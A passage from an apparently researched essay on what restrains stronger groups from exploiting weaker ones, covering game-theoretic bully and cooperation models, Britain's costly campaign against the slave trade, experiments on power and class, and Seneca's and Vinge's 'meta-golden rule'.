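But the records miss many disturbances and include some trivial ones, which would hide much of any real effect. Dower and colleagues therefore used the prevalence of serfdom to predict how much unrest each district had. By this method, peasants' share of the seats falls from 48.3% in the calm district to 38.5% in the turbulent one. The larger estimate is right only if serfdom did not affect the allocation in some other way, such as by making officials think former serfs unfit to govern. Dower and colleagues found no sign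 of this in the historical record. They also got similar, though less precise, results when they predicted unrest from religious divisions instead.

In turbulent Solikamskii, the government gave the landed gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In two mostly peaceful districts of Kazan province that had about as many nobles as Solikamskii, it let peasants dominate the councils.

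So far, this fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But if rulers share power because the poor would not believe a promise of future payments, frequent unrest should benefit peasants most where they have no council and can rely only on threats. Dower and colleagues tested this by counting the rural schools that opened between 1860 and 1880, and found the opposite. Unrest had a more negative relationship with new schools in districts without councils. Officials may have wanted to keep power and money away from people they feared. Dower and colleagues conclude that no existing model explains both results.

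Getting the vote may also bring the poor less than the model assumes. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, found that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality and tends to increase it in some conditions, including where a few people own most of the land.

### Avoiding bullies

Coalitions require people to agree on a target and trust one another to act. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) asked in *Avoiding the Bullies* whether people could instead control a bully just by choosing whom to deal with. In their model, one player visits another, and each decides whether to fight over a resource or yield, strategies that game theorists call hawk and dove. The higher-ranked player wins any fight.

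| | Other player fights | Other player yields |
|---|---|---|
| You fight | *f* if you rank higher, 0 if you rank lower | 1 |
| You yield | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The stronger player gains *f*, a number from 0 to 1, from a fight. When *f* is small, the players learn a convention that avoids fighting. Either guests choose to fight and hosts yield, or the reverse. One player then gets 1 and the other 0.4, and they take turns as guest and host.

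The top player has no reason to keep the convention once *f* reaches 0.4. If *f* is 0.3, she does better to yield to someone who fights, because she gets 0.4 by yielding and 0.3 by fighting. If *f* is 0.5, she does better to fight whatever the other player does. Lower-ranked players need a larger *f* before they do better by fighting, because they lose some of their fights. With 20 players who meet at random, fighting is the best choice for the top four when *f* is 0.5 and for the top nine when it is 0.7.

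Bullying by the strong eventually changes how the weak behave. When the lowest-ranked player visits someone and fights, she gets 1 if the host yields and nothing if the host fights. If she yields, she gets 0.6 or 0.4, so fighting is better only while fewer than half of the hosts fight. In the simulations with random meetings, the convention collapsed near *f* = 0.7. The top half of the players then always fought, and the bottom half always yielded.

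When players could choose whom to visit, the convention survived even at very high values of *f*. Players kept returning to hosts with whom they had done well before, so they learned to visit people who yielded and avoid bullies. Players who always fought never made up more than about a fifth of the population. Everyone else settled on yielding to guests, and even the weakest player could find a host who would yield to her. Nobody had to organise this, and it worked even when players changed their visiting habits very slowly.

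However, the model limits what a bully can do. Players can refuse to visit her but cannot stop her from visiting them. A host who yields still gets 0.4, so each visit leaves the host better off. Low-ranked players even earned more than high-ranked ones because they had more visitors. If a bully's visit instead took 0.4 from the host, as a raid might, hosts would be worse off the more such visits they received. The Athenians invaded Melos even though its people had avoided them as far as they could.

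### Bullies who lose their power

Foley and colleagues then let rank depend on how much each player had earned, which produced a cycle:

1. A player who yields to guests attracts many visitors, earns more than others and rises in rank.
2. Once she outranks most of her visitors, she learns that she can win fights at home, and stops yielding.
3. The visitors learn to go elsewhere, and her income falls.
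4. Her rank falls with it. She starts losing fights, learns to yield again, and attracts new visitors.

In the long run, every player spent about the same amount of time at each rank, and their earnings evened out. Fights made up about 11% of meetings, compared with 31% when players met at random and ranks were fixed. The cycles were shorter when *f* was larger, because a player who gains more from fighting becomes a bully sooner.

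The bully loses her power only because it comes from people who can leave her. If she could live on her savings, or on income from a mine that didn't depend on visitors, people could avoid her without weakening her. When people are slow to change whom they deal with, the cycles can also become so long that a bully's advantage is in practice permanent. Foley and colleagues suggest this could be one reason the rich often get richer, even where people are free to choose their partners.

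### How unequal can partners be?

Threatening to stop cooperating works only on someone who benefits from the cooperation. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a game in which people repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a common pool.

Suppose two players have 100 between them and can contribute to a pool that they share equally. The pool multiplies the more productive player's contributions by 1.9 and the other player's by 1.3.

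| More productive player has | Less productive player has | Each gets if both contribute everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 75 | 25 | 87.5 |
| 25 | 75 | 72.5 |

Each player is tempted to keep her own money and share what the other puts in, because a contribution of 1 returns at most 0.95 to the person who makes it. Reciprocity can overcome this temptation if each stops contributing when the other does. But in the last row, the less productive player gets 72.5 from full cooperation and would have 75 by keeping all her own money. She loses nothing if cooperation ends, so the other player's threat to stop contributing has no effect on her.

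Hauser and colleagues found that extreme inequality prevents cooperation. The total payoff is largest when the more productive people also have more money, and cooperation quickly breaks down when the less productive have more. According to Nature Asia, an online experiment with two-player games supported these results.

This is only partly good for a weaker group. In the second row, the stronger player has more money and higher productivity, yet she gains 12.5 by cooperating, so the weaker player can threaten to stop cooperating. But if the stronger player had 90 and the weaker one 10, each would get 92 from cooperation. The stronger player would then gain only 2, and at 95 to 5 she would do better alone.

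### Soybeans and their bacteria

The power to cut off a bad partner also matters between species. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, small lumps on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Since one plant houses many bacteria, a strain that took the food but supplied no nitrogen would save energy while others kept the plant alive.

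In an experiment published in 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues made normally cooperative bacteria cheat their host plants by replacing the air around some of the roots with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria almost no nitrogen to supply. They did this with whole plants, with half of a plant's roots and with single nodules. Each time, these bacteria left about half as many descendants as the others. Measurements suggested that the plant had reduced their oxygen supply, but the experiment did not prove that this was how it punished them.

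The plant needs no foresight to do this, only a way to respond differently to nodules that supply nitrogen and those that don't. It is also in a much better position than its bacteria, because it can starve one nodule and feed another, while bacteria inside a nodule cannot move to another plant. The ability to choose partners helps whichever side has it, which is often the stronger side. A plantation owner who can hire from a crowd of landless workers can likewise easily avoid troublemakers.

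### When numbers and avoidance fail

The !Kung could ambush their killer because he was one man with no spies. Surveillance makes such plots more dangerous, especially for large coalitions. Suppose that one person in 20 is an informer. A plot that needs 3 people has an 86% chance of including no informers, but a plot that needs 30 has only a 21% chance, and one that needs 60 has about a 5% chance. As the capability gap widens, the weaker group needs more people to resist, which also makes its plans harder to keep secret.

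A ruler can also break up a coalition by satisfying part of it. The British Reform Act gave the vote to better-off householders and tenant farmers. The Whig leaders expected these people to support aristocratic rule, and many voters may have hoped that reform would separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. If a revolt needs both groups, the ruler can prevent it with fewer concessions by satisfying only the group that asks for less. The other group is left weaker because it has lost its allies.

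People can avoid a bully only if there is somebody better to deal with. Foley and colleagues assume that a bully cannot stop others from changing partners, but the Caribbean planters did roughly that with trespass laws and restrictions on emigration. Being able to change partners also helps little if the strong have all agreed to offer the same bad terms.

Finally, the gap in capability may be too wide for any number of people to close. Boehm's foragers could gang up on a strong man because they had the same weapons he did. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army of about 50,000 fought a British and Egyptian force half that size, which had machine guns and modern artillery. Around 10,000 men died in the larger army and fewer than 50 in the smaller one.

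## Moral conviction, and how power affects moral judgement

After a battle as one-sided as Omdurman, the losers cannot make the winners hold back. Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would still restrain the stronger side. To test this, we need cases where a stronger group gave up something valuable for people who could not have forced it to. The most expensive known case is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade.

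British ships carried just over half of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. In 1807, Parliament banned the trade for British subjects. In 1833, it voted to free the slaves in Britain's Caribbean colonies. British governments kept pressing other countries to give up the trade until 1867, when Cuba banned further imports.

### What Britain gave up

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition cost Britain little. In his account, the sugar islands were already in decline, and ending slavery suited an industrial economy that no longer needed them. If so, British restraint was self-interested. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the islands were thriving when Parliament voted for abolition.

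The trade figures support Drescher. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07. In the 35 years after abolition, their sugar output fell by nearly 25%, while output in competing slave economies grew by more than 210%. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) treats Williams's claim of decline as discredited.

Industry and trade enlarged an urban middle class that wanted political influence and mostly did not live off slavery. Many abolitionists came from this class, so its growth may help explain why they gained the power to act on their convictions, even though abolition was unprofitable.

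Kaufmann and Pape estimated what the campaign cost Britain in an average year between 1808 and 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
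| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

They give the total as 1.78%, but the rows add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which they may have left out because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders. Either total is far above the 0.23% of national income that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mainly of disease.

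Government spending on suppression and compensation came to only 0.14% of national income a year. Most of the rest of Kaufmann and Pape's estimate is business that Britons would have done if they had kept trading in slaves, so it depends on guesses about how that business would have grown. But forgone profit is a real cost of restraint. Even if they overestimated the total threefold, Britain gave up about 0.6% of its income every year for sixty years.

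### Why abolitionists accepted the cost

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery was wrong, but hardly anyone acted against it. The movement that began in the 1780s drew its core support from Dissenters, who were Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Kaufmann and Pape argue that Dissenters were willing to pay so much to oppose slavery because they saw it as part of a corruption that also harmed them at home. Colonial planters persecuted Dissenting missionaries, and the aristocracy and established church, which sided with the planters, kept Dissenters out of universities and public offices.

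Many Dissenters also believed that God punished nations for their sins. Britain had just lost its American colonies, which seemed to confirm this. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the conditions for the campaign to begin.

Someone who gives up sugar profits because she believes this will save her country from divine punishment is acting prudently, so her behaviour is weak evidence of what people will sacrifice for others when they expect nothing in return. Other abolitionists clearly expected to lose money. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they thought ending it would reduce their exports to Africa.

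Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for foreigners is almost never strong enough to make a country accept large sacrifices, and that these are more likely when they are part of a programme to reform the country itself. Abolitionists recognised Africans as fellow children of God but had little knowledge of or respect for African cultures. They hoped to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers, which is closer to paternal care than to coexistence under shared rules.

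### How a minority got its way

Before 1807, only about 30 members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition. Most of the public could not vote, but they could make themselves heard through petitions. In 1788, abolitionists sent Parliament 102 petitions with more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791 and 1792, they sent 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, a number equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how people across social and religious divides also boycotted sugar grown by slaves.

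Parliament did not act for another fifteen years. The French Revolution frightened conservatives into opposing almost every reform, and the House of Lords had already blocked a bill that the Commons passed. By 1806, the danger of revolution had faded, and abolition looked like a concession that would let the ruling class appear responsive to the public without giving up any power at home, since the people who would lose most were a small group of planters and merchants.

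After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters. This gave them great influence because the main parties were evenly matched. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the parties ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points. Suppose that 41 of every 100 voters always support the Whigs, 38 always support the Tories, and 21 support whichever party does more against slavery. Either party wins if it gets those 21 votes. But if 55 voters always supported the Whigs, the party could ignore the abolitionists and still win.

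Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting alliance a "saintly logroll". Politicians usually logroll by trading votes on different issues. Abolitionists had little to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and disagreed among themselves about much else, so a party that wanted their support had to adopt their cause.

In May 1833, abolitionists presented 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of people who could vote. That year Parliament voted to free the slaves, but it first made them serve as unpaid "apprentices" and paid their owners 20 million pounds. When the apprenticeships proved little better than slavery, another round of petitions led the government to end them early, in 1838.

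### What the slaves did themselves

Enslaved people had no vote in Britain, but they influenced those who did. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789 and toured the country to promote it. Others rebelled, and after a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, militias led by planters killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. These reprisals turned many British churchgoers further against the planters just before a general election.

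The revolt also gave Parliament a selfish reason to act. Thomas Buxton, the abolitionists' leader in the Commons, warned in 1832 that the colonies would face civil war if slavery continued. Emancipation is therefore harder to attribute to principle alone, since keeping slaves by force might soon have cost much more. Ending the slave trade is clearer evidence of moral conviction, because British ships could have gone on carrying captives to Cuba and Brazil without Britain having to put down any revolt there.

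Revolt did not reliably help. In Cuba, a bloody uprising in 1844 led to a harsh crackdown on free black people, and a law the next year forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves. Jamaica's rebels, unlike Cuba's, had the sympathy of an organised public in the ruling country that was about to vote.

### Where British restraint gave way

Sugar grown by free workers cost more than sugar grown by slaves. Britain protected its own colonies with import duties, which cost consumers at least 5 million pounds a year from 1835 to 1846. In 1841, the abolitionists helped bring down a government that wanted to remove this protection, but Parliament removed it five years later. Sugar production grew quickly in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, close to the highest number ever.

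The naval patrols off West Africa continued after Parliament defeated an 1850 motion to withdraw the ships. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason politicians supported the patrols. So principle could still decide how politicians voted more than forty years after abolition. But the patrols cost the country far less than the sugar duties did, and most people never noticed the expense. A mass movement opposed the abolitionists only when their policy made food more expensive.

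Britain's aim was moral, but it pursued that aim more boldly against weak countries than strong ones. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. When the United States objected to searches in 1841 and again in 1858, Britain backed down rather than risk a major war.

### Compassion as the only protection

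Animals cannot petition, vote or organise a revolt, and Hume thought they were plainly in the position of his powerless creatures. Compassion has still led people to pass laws that protect them. Britain banned cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822. Two years later, Buxton and the antislavery leader William Wilberforce helped found the world's first animal welfare charity. The European Union has banned the barest cages for laying hens since 2012, and a 2022 British law recognised octopuses and crabs as sentient.

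Over the same period, people came to use far more animals. They slaughtered about 8 billion land animals for food in 1961 and now slaughter more than 80 billion a year, most of them chickens. The human population has less than tripled since 1961. Fish farms probably kill at least as many animals each year as land farming does.

Despite these numbers, the laws may have helped, since farmers might treat each animal worse without such laws. Raising more animals is also not necessarily bad if the animals live well. But much of the growth came from chickens kept indoors in large, crowded flocks. If better laws had halved the average animal's suffering since 1961, a tenfold rise in numbers would still have made total suffering five times as great.

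The laws also tend to be weakest where protection would cost most. The United States has required humane methods of slaughter since 1958, but the government does not apply this law to chickens, which make up more than nine in ten of the land animals killed there. Many American states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a farmer may legally keep a pig in a crate too small for it to turn around, even where beating a dog can lead to prison.

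People sometimes accept costs as voters that they avoid as shoppers. In 2018, about 63% of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, at a time when most eggs sold in America came from caged hens. A shopper who buys more expensive eggs pays the whole difference to help very few hens, whereas a law makes everyone pay and helps millions. Compassion therefore seems to achieve more when people can act on it through institutions, though the institutions still depend on people who gain nothing from them.

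*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) draws lessons from abolition for the movement against animal farming. Kaufmann and Pape's account suggests that this movement has a harder task than the abolitionists had. Abolition hurt a small group of planters badly and cost most households a little, whereas ending animal farming would change what nearly every household eats. Animals also cannot publish their life stories, as some formerly enslaved people did.

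### Safety, scarcity and the spread of moral concern

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, offer an explanation of why people sometimes extend moral concern to those who cannot repay it. (This is the same Allen Buchanan who contrasted justice as reciprocity with subject-centred justice.) Their chapter *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Inclusivist Moral Progress* starts with water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators during development. Armour uses energy and slows them down, so they do better without it where there are no predators.

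Buchanan and Powell think people's hostility to outsiders develops in a similar way. Strangers could bring our ancestors violence or disease and compete with them for scarce food. People who grow up with signs of such threats tend to develop a morality that covers only their own group, while those who grow up in safety and plenty can develop one that includes outsiders, and perhaps some animals. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", and they expect it to shrink if harsh conditions return or if enough people come to believe they have returned.

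They use this account to reject what they call evolutionary conservatism. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, a critical reply, describes this as the view that our inherited psychology significantly limits how inclusive morality can become. A conservative could answer that such limits would produce exactly this kind of morality, one that survives only in comfortable conditions. The two sides may then disagree mainly about how long people can maintain those conditions.

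British history only partly fits the theory. Abolition stalled while Britain feared revolution and invasion, and it passed after the navy's victory at Trafalgar made the country safer. But emancipation followed a depression, two poor harvests and widespread riots. These hardships helped the abolitionists by increasing the demand for political reform and bringing in a government that needed Dissenters' votes.

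The theory also explains cruelty that comes from fear better than cruelty from greed. Absentee planters living in English country houses were among the safest and richest people in the world, and they fought to keep their slaves. Meat consumption has also tended to rise as countries became richer. Safety and wealth may make people more willing to consider outsiders' interests, but they also give people more power to exploit outsiders. Buchanan and Powell can reply that they consider good conditions necessary, but not sufficient, for inclusive morality to spread and last.

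If their theory is right, a very wide capability gap could sometimes protect a weaker group, because the stronger group would have nothing to fear from the weaker one. Most of the other sources of restraint weaken as the gap widens. However, a group that exploits others has reason to fear them even when they are weak. Caribbean planters constantly feared slave plots, some of them imaginary, and punished people harshly for them.

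### How power distorts moral reasoning

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson begins a lecture on moral progress with the story of John Newton, who captained a slave ship and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade at the time. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

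Anderson thinks power helps to explain this kind of blindness. People with unchecked power over others easily mistake what suits them for what is right, and they can ignore anyone who complains. Suppose a practice benefits the stronger group by 6 and harms the weaker group by 10. An impartial judge would reject it. If members of the stronger group hear about only half of the harm, they will estimate it at 5 and approve of the practice, even if they care about both groups equally. Thinking harder will not correct the mistake, because they are missing what the weaker group would have told them.

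Contempt for outsiders makes it easier to ignore their views. In a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan writes that tribalism brands outsiders as incapable of reasoning. A group that believes this has no reason to ask what they think.

In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that people can improve their moral principles by trying to live by them, and are more likely to correct their biases if everyone affected can help design the experiment and interpret the results. Her example is the end of slavery. Planters judged emancipation largely by how much sugar their estates produced, and many abolitionists had also hoped that freed people would make productive plantation workers. Freed people had their own ideas of freedom, and many wanted to farm for themselves. Their disputes with employers helped shape what others understood by free labour.

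The British campaign against slavery supports Anderson's diagnosis, that power biases moral judgement, better than her remedy, which is participation by the weaker group. Dissenters had no slaves and little power, so they had less reason than the planters to excuse slavery. But British voters decided to end it without giving the slaves any say in the law, so the slaves' participation was not essential to ending the worst abuse. Their exclusion mattered more afterwards, when Parliament compensated the owners, gave the slaves nothing, and left the planters in charge of the colonial courts.

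Anderson's argument also relies heavily on the history of slavery, where later generations agree about who was right. In an unresolved dispute, the weaker group may be biased too, since it also gains from judgements in its favour. This is a reason to hear both sides, and it counts most strongly against letting the stronger group decide alone.

### Experiments on wealth and selfishness

Psychologists have tried to test whether privilege makes people selfish. The best-known evidence comes from *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012). The researchers watched cars at a busy crossroads in California and found that drivers of more expensive-looking cars were more likely to cut in front of others. These drivers were also less likely to stop for someone waiting at a pedestrian crossing.

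In the laboratory, Piff and colleagues then asked some people to compare themselves with those at the bottom of society, which made them feel higher in rank, and asked others to compare themselves with those at the top. They then offered everyone sweets from a jar meant for children in a nearby laboratory. The people who felt higher in rank took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60. In another study, people who rated their own social class higher were more likely to exaggerate their dice rolls to win a prize. An earlier paper, *Having less, giving more*, had found lower-class people more generous, trusting and helpful across four studies.

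Some of these results rest on little data. The pedestrian study covered 152 cars, only 5 in the lowest of five status groups and 13 in the highest. In *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* (2023), Jung and colleagues repeated both traffic studies with larger samples and a plan registered in advance, and found no sign that higher-status drivers behaved worse. An Austrian study, *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023), tested 374 drivers at a marked crossing and 365 at an unmarked one, and found no link between the car's status and the driver's behaviour at either. That paper also lists several earlier studies that did reproduce a link between class and unethical behaviour. FORRT's online record of replications, *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, lists two failures and one mixed result.

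Studies of kindness rather than wrongdoing show almost the opposite pattern. *Social class and prosociality* (2025) combines 471 studies with more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies, and finds that higher-class people are slightly more helpful and generous. The correlation is 0.065, so class accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in how helpful and generous people are. The correlation falls to 0.016 when people act in private.

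Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, think both sides have found something real. They reanalysed part of the same data and found a correlation between social class and helping of 0.10 when people didn't meet the person in need, as in giving to charity, but only 0.03 when they helped face to face. They think this is because richer people can afford to give more, while poorer people feel more connected to someone in front of them. The differences are too small for us to infer much about how a ruling class will behave.

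### Experiments on power

A rich driver has no authority over the pedestrian, so experiments that give people power over others test Anderson's claim more directly. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes a 1972 experiment in which David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise a subordinate. He told half of them that they had several institutional powers to motivate that person. Almost all of the students in that half used these powers, and having them greatly affected how they judged their own performance and their subordinate's. Anderson describes this kind of distortion, but 28 students are too few to show how common it is.

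Later researchers mostly tried to make people feel powerful briefly, for example by asking them to remember a time when they had power. In *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, people who felt powerful condemned others' cheating more but cheated more themselves. When people thought their power was illegitimate, the pattern reversed, and they judged themselves more strictly than others. This is worrying for weaker groups, because ruling groups usually teach their members that they deserve to rule.

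Other results of this kind have not held up well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* reports that a large replication project found no evidence for a well-known claim that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the standard methods for making people feel powerful failed to do so in two of three preregistered studies. An experiment cannot test the effects of power if its method does not make people feel powerful.

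The largest review so far suggests that power makes people act more freely on whatever motives they have. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combines 432 papers with almost 270,000 participants, and finds that powerful people pay more attention to rewards and are less inhibited. The effects include more aggression and sexual harassment but also more helping and speaking up, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). On this view, giving power to a cruel person is dangerous and giving it to a kind person may be useful, but a weaker group rarely gets to choose who rules it.

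Having an audience may affect how helpful people are more than power itself does. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) reviewed 48 papers and found that feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on helpfulness. When others could see what they did, powerful people were much more helpful than powerless ones, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. In private they seemed less helpful, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both findings come from only a few experiments. The private finding also needs checking, because 5 of the 13 results behind it lie outside their own confidence intervals in the published table, which suggests that some plus or minus signs are wrong.

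If the effect is real, who is watching matters a great deal. A planter's neighbours were mostly other planters, who might have thought less of him for being lenient. British newspapers and missionaries gave him a different audience, one he had good reason to resent. For ethical reasons, none of these experiments gave anyone lasting, unaccountable power over another group, so they neither confirm nor refute Anderson's account of slave societies. History remains the better evidence about those societies.

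### What keeps moral restraint going

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is strong evidence that a powerful country can accept large losses for a moral cause, and do so for more than a generation. It does little to show that conviction alone is enough, since even at its height the movement also needed evenly matched political parties and the right to petition.

Institutions help a policy last because its supporters don't have to keep winning the same argument. Suppose a policy lapses unless its supporters win a vote every year, and they have a 90% chance each time. It has about a 12% chance of surviving for 20 years. If it instead continues until opponents repeal it, and they have a 2% chance of doing so each year, it has a 67% chance. The British Foreign Office set up a Slave Trade Department in 1821, whose officials kept working when public interest faded. By the 1840s, some politicians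 also thought that giving up the campaign against the slave trade would damage the country's prestige.

Institutions that the stronger group controls can also protect exploitation, as the colonial courts did after emancipation. Members of the weaker group need a way to report what is happening to them and to object to what others decide for them. Animals depend on people to do this, and those people may misjudge what an animal needs or lose interest.

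Being able to speak may still not protect a weaker group if the stronger group changes its mind. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1790s, but Napoleon set out to restore it in 1802. In Guadeloupe, his troops defeated the black soldiers and former slaves who resisted, and slavery continued there until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, former slaves who had been fighting for a decade defeated the French army, and in 1804 they founded Haiti.

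## Changing ranks and uncertainty about who will be stronger

In 1789, the planters of Saint-Domingue, the colony that became Haiti, owned nearly half a million slaves. In 1804, Haiti's first leader, the former slave Jean-Jacques Dessalines, had most of the remaining French colonists killed. A stronger group that foresees such a reversal may treat the weaker one better, hoping for mercy later, or worse, hoping to prevent the reversal.

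### The meta-golden rule

In Letter 47 of his *Moral Letters to Lucilius*, written in the 60s AD, the Roman philosopher Seneca urged slave owners to show mercy: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." If they replied that they had no master, he answered that they might get one yet, as Hecuba, the queen of Troy, did in old age. He had also seen a man wait in vain outside the door of his former slave Callistus, who by then had great power at the emperor's court. The man had once put Callistus up for sale among the slaves he thought worthless. Seneca wanted owners to talk and eat with their slaves but did not ask them to free anyone.

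The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge repeated the rule in a 1993 essay on superhuman machines, calling it the "Meta-Golden Rule." He credited it to the statistician I. J. Good, author of *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), but could not find where Good had stated it. Vinge liked the idea but admitted that its payoff was hard to express in game-theoretic terms. The payoff is hard to express because people can follow the rule for at least four different reasons.

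One reason for restraint is fairness, which requires a powerful person to treat those below her as she thinks those above should treat her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* notes that the ordinary golden rule had a very limited social scope in the cultures where it began. Seneca applied his version to slaves, because they are born, breathe and die as their owners do. This argument persuades only people who already care about consistency or about the slaves, since Big could admit that he would hate to be burned by someone bigger and still burn Little.

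Seneca's remark about Hecuba suggests that kindness is also a form of insurance. Suppose that treating her slaves decently leaves an owner worse off by 1 unit, that she has one chance in 50 of becoming a slave herself, and that decent treatment would then be worth 100 units to her. The expected benefit is 2 units, but only if her kindness now makes someone treat her decently later. Hecuba's captors had no reason to care how she had treated her own slaves. Callistus's master had more reason to be careful, because his own slave rose above him. Without such a personal link, a custom or a reputation rule has to make earlier kindness lead to decent treatment later, as in Vanderschraaf's game, where chance assigned the roles.

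A stronger observer can also give the powerful a selfish reason to be kind. In a story Seneca tells elsewhere, the emperor Augustus was dining with a rich man, Vedius Pollio, who ordered a slave thrown to his lampreys for breaking a crystal cup. Augustus freed the slave, had the rest of the crystal smashed and ordered the fishpond filled in. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, extends this idea to humanity. He thinks that far more powerful beings probably exist, such as distant civilisations or the makers of a simulation we live in, and that this "cosmic host" may have preferences about how we behave. Such an observer gives a selfish group reason to be kind only if it can learn or predict what the group does, prefers kindness, and rewards or punishes the group accordingly. We have much less evidence about the cosmic host than Romans of the time had about Augustus.

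A stranger reason for kindness applies even when no one is watching. Suppose a woman thinks that those above her reason much as she does. If she decides to be kind to those below her, this is evidence that those above will be kind to her. Say that she gives up 1 unit of welfare by being kind, that good treatment from above is worth 20 units, and that her decision raises her estimate of getting it from 40% to 50%. Kindness then seems to bring her an expected benefit of 2 units. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it indicates about the world, this benefit is a reason to be kind. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of an act matter, so she should keep the 1 unit because her choice does not influence theirs.

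If a group knows it is the strongest there will ever be, neither an observer nor similar reasoning can restrain it. It has no stronger group to please, and its position is no longer like that of the weaker groups, so their choices are little evidence of what it will choose. If the second-strongest group also knows this, it cannot expect its kindness to earn it better treatment from the strongest. Among selfish parties, the rule therefore works only while even the strongest suspects that something stronger exists or will exist. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed humanity might no longer have.

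### Parties that take turns in power

In *The Dynamics of Political Compromise* (2000), the economists Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul studied a more predictable loss of power. In their model, two political parties divide a fixed amount of benefits in every period. The party in power can take everything, no court enforces agreements, and which party rules next depends on chance.

In a simplified version, the parties divide 1 unit a year. If they always share equally, each gets half a unit a year, which is worth 0.71 as much to them as a whole unit. If a ruling party ever takes everything, sharing ends, and from then on whoever rules takes everything.

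We can work out what a ruling party gains by breaking the arrangement. Call the yearly chance that power changes hands *q*. This year the ruling party gets 1 more than its rival. Next year it has the same advantage with probability 1 − *q* and the same disadvantage with probability *q*, so its expected advantage is 1 − 2*q* times as large. With a discount factor of *d*, its average yearly advantage over its rival is

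(1 − *d*)/(1 − *d*(1 − 2*q*)).

The two parties' averages add up to 1, so the ruling party's average is half the sum of 1 and this advantage. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9. Its last column gives the largest share, up to half, that each party can rely on the other to leave it when the other is in power.

| Yearly chance that power changes hands | Ruling party's average if it takes everything | Largest share it will leave its rival |
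|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.76 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 3% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

Equal sharing lasts if the chance of losing power is at least about 8% a year. Below that, the more secure the ruling party is, the less it leaves its rival, and a party that can never lose power leaves nothing. A party that expects to recover quickly also has little reason to share. If its yearly chance of losing power is 10%, taking everything is worth 0.68 when its yearly chance of regaining power is also 10%, but 0.86 when that chance is 50%.

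The parties must also dislike extremes. If every unit were worth the same to them, sharing equally would bring in 0.5 a year and taking everything would always bring in more, so each would take everything whenever it held power. Where parties do share, Dixit and colleagues found that under the best arrangements the division changes only when the party in power would otherwise take everything, and then by just enough to prevent that.

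This is compatible with Olson's account, in which the bandit expected to stay and held back to protect his own future revenue, whereas Dixit and colleagues' ruling party shares because it expects to need its rival's restraint. A party has no such reason to share if it will leave the country when it loses power, or if its successors will not remember how it behaved. The FDLR could expect no favours from the villages it was losing, so it plundered them.

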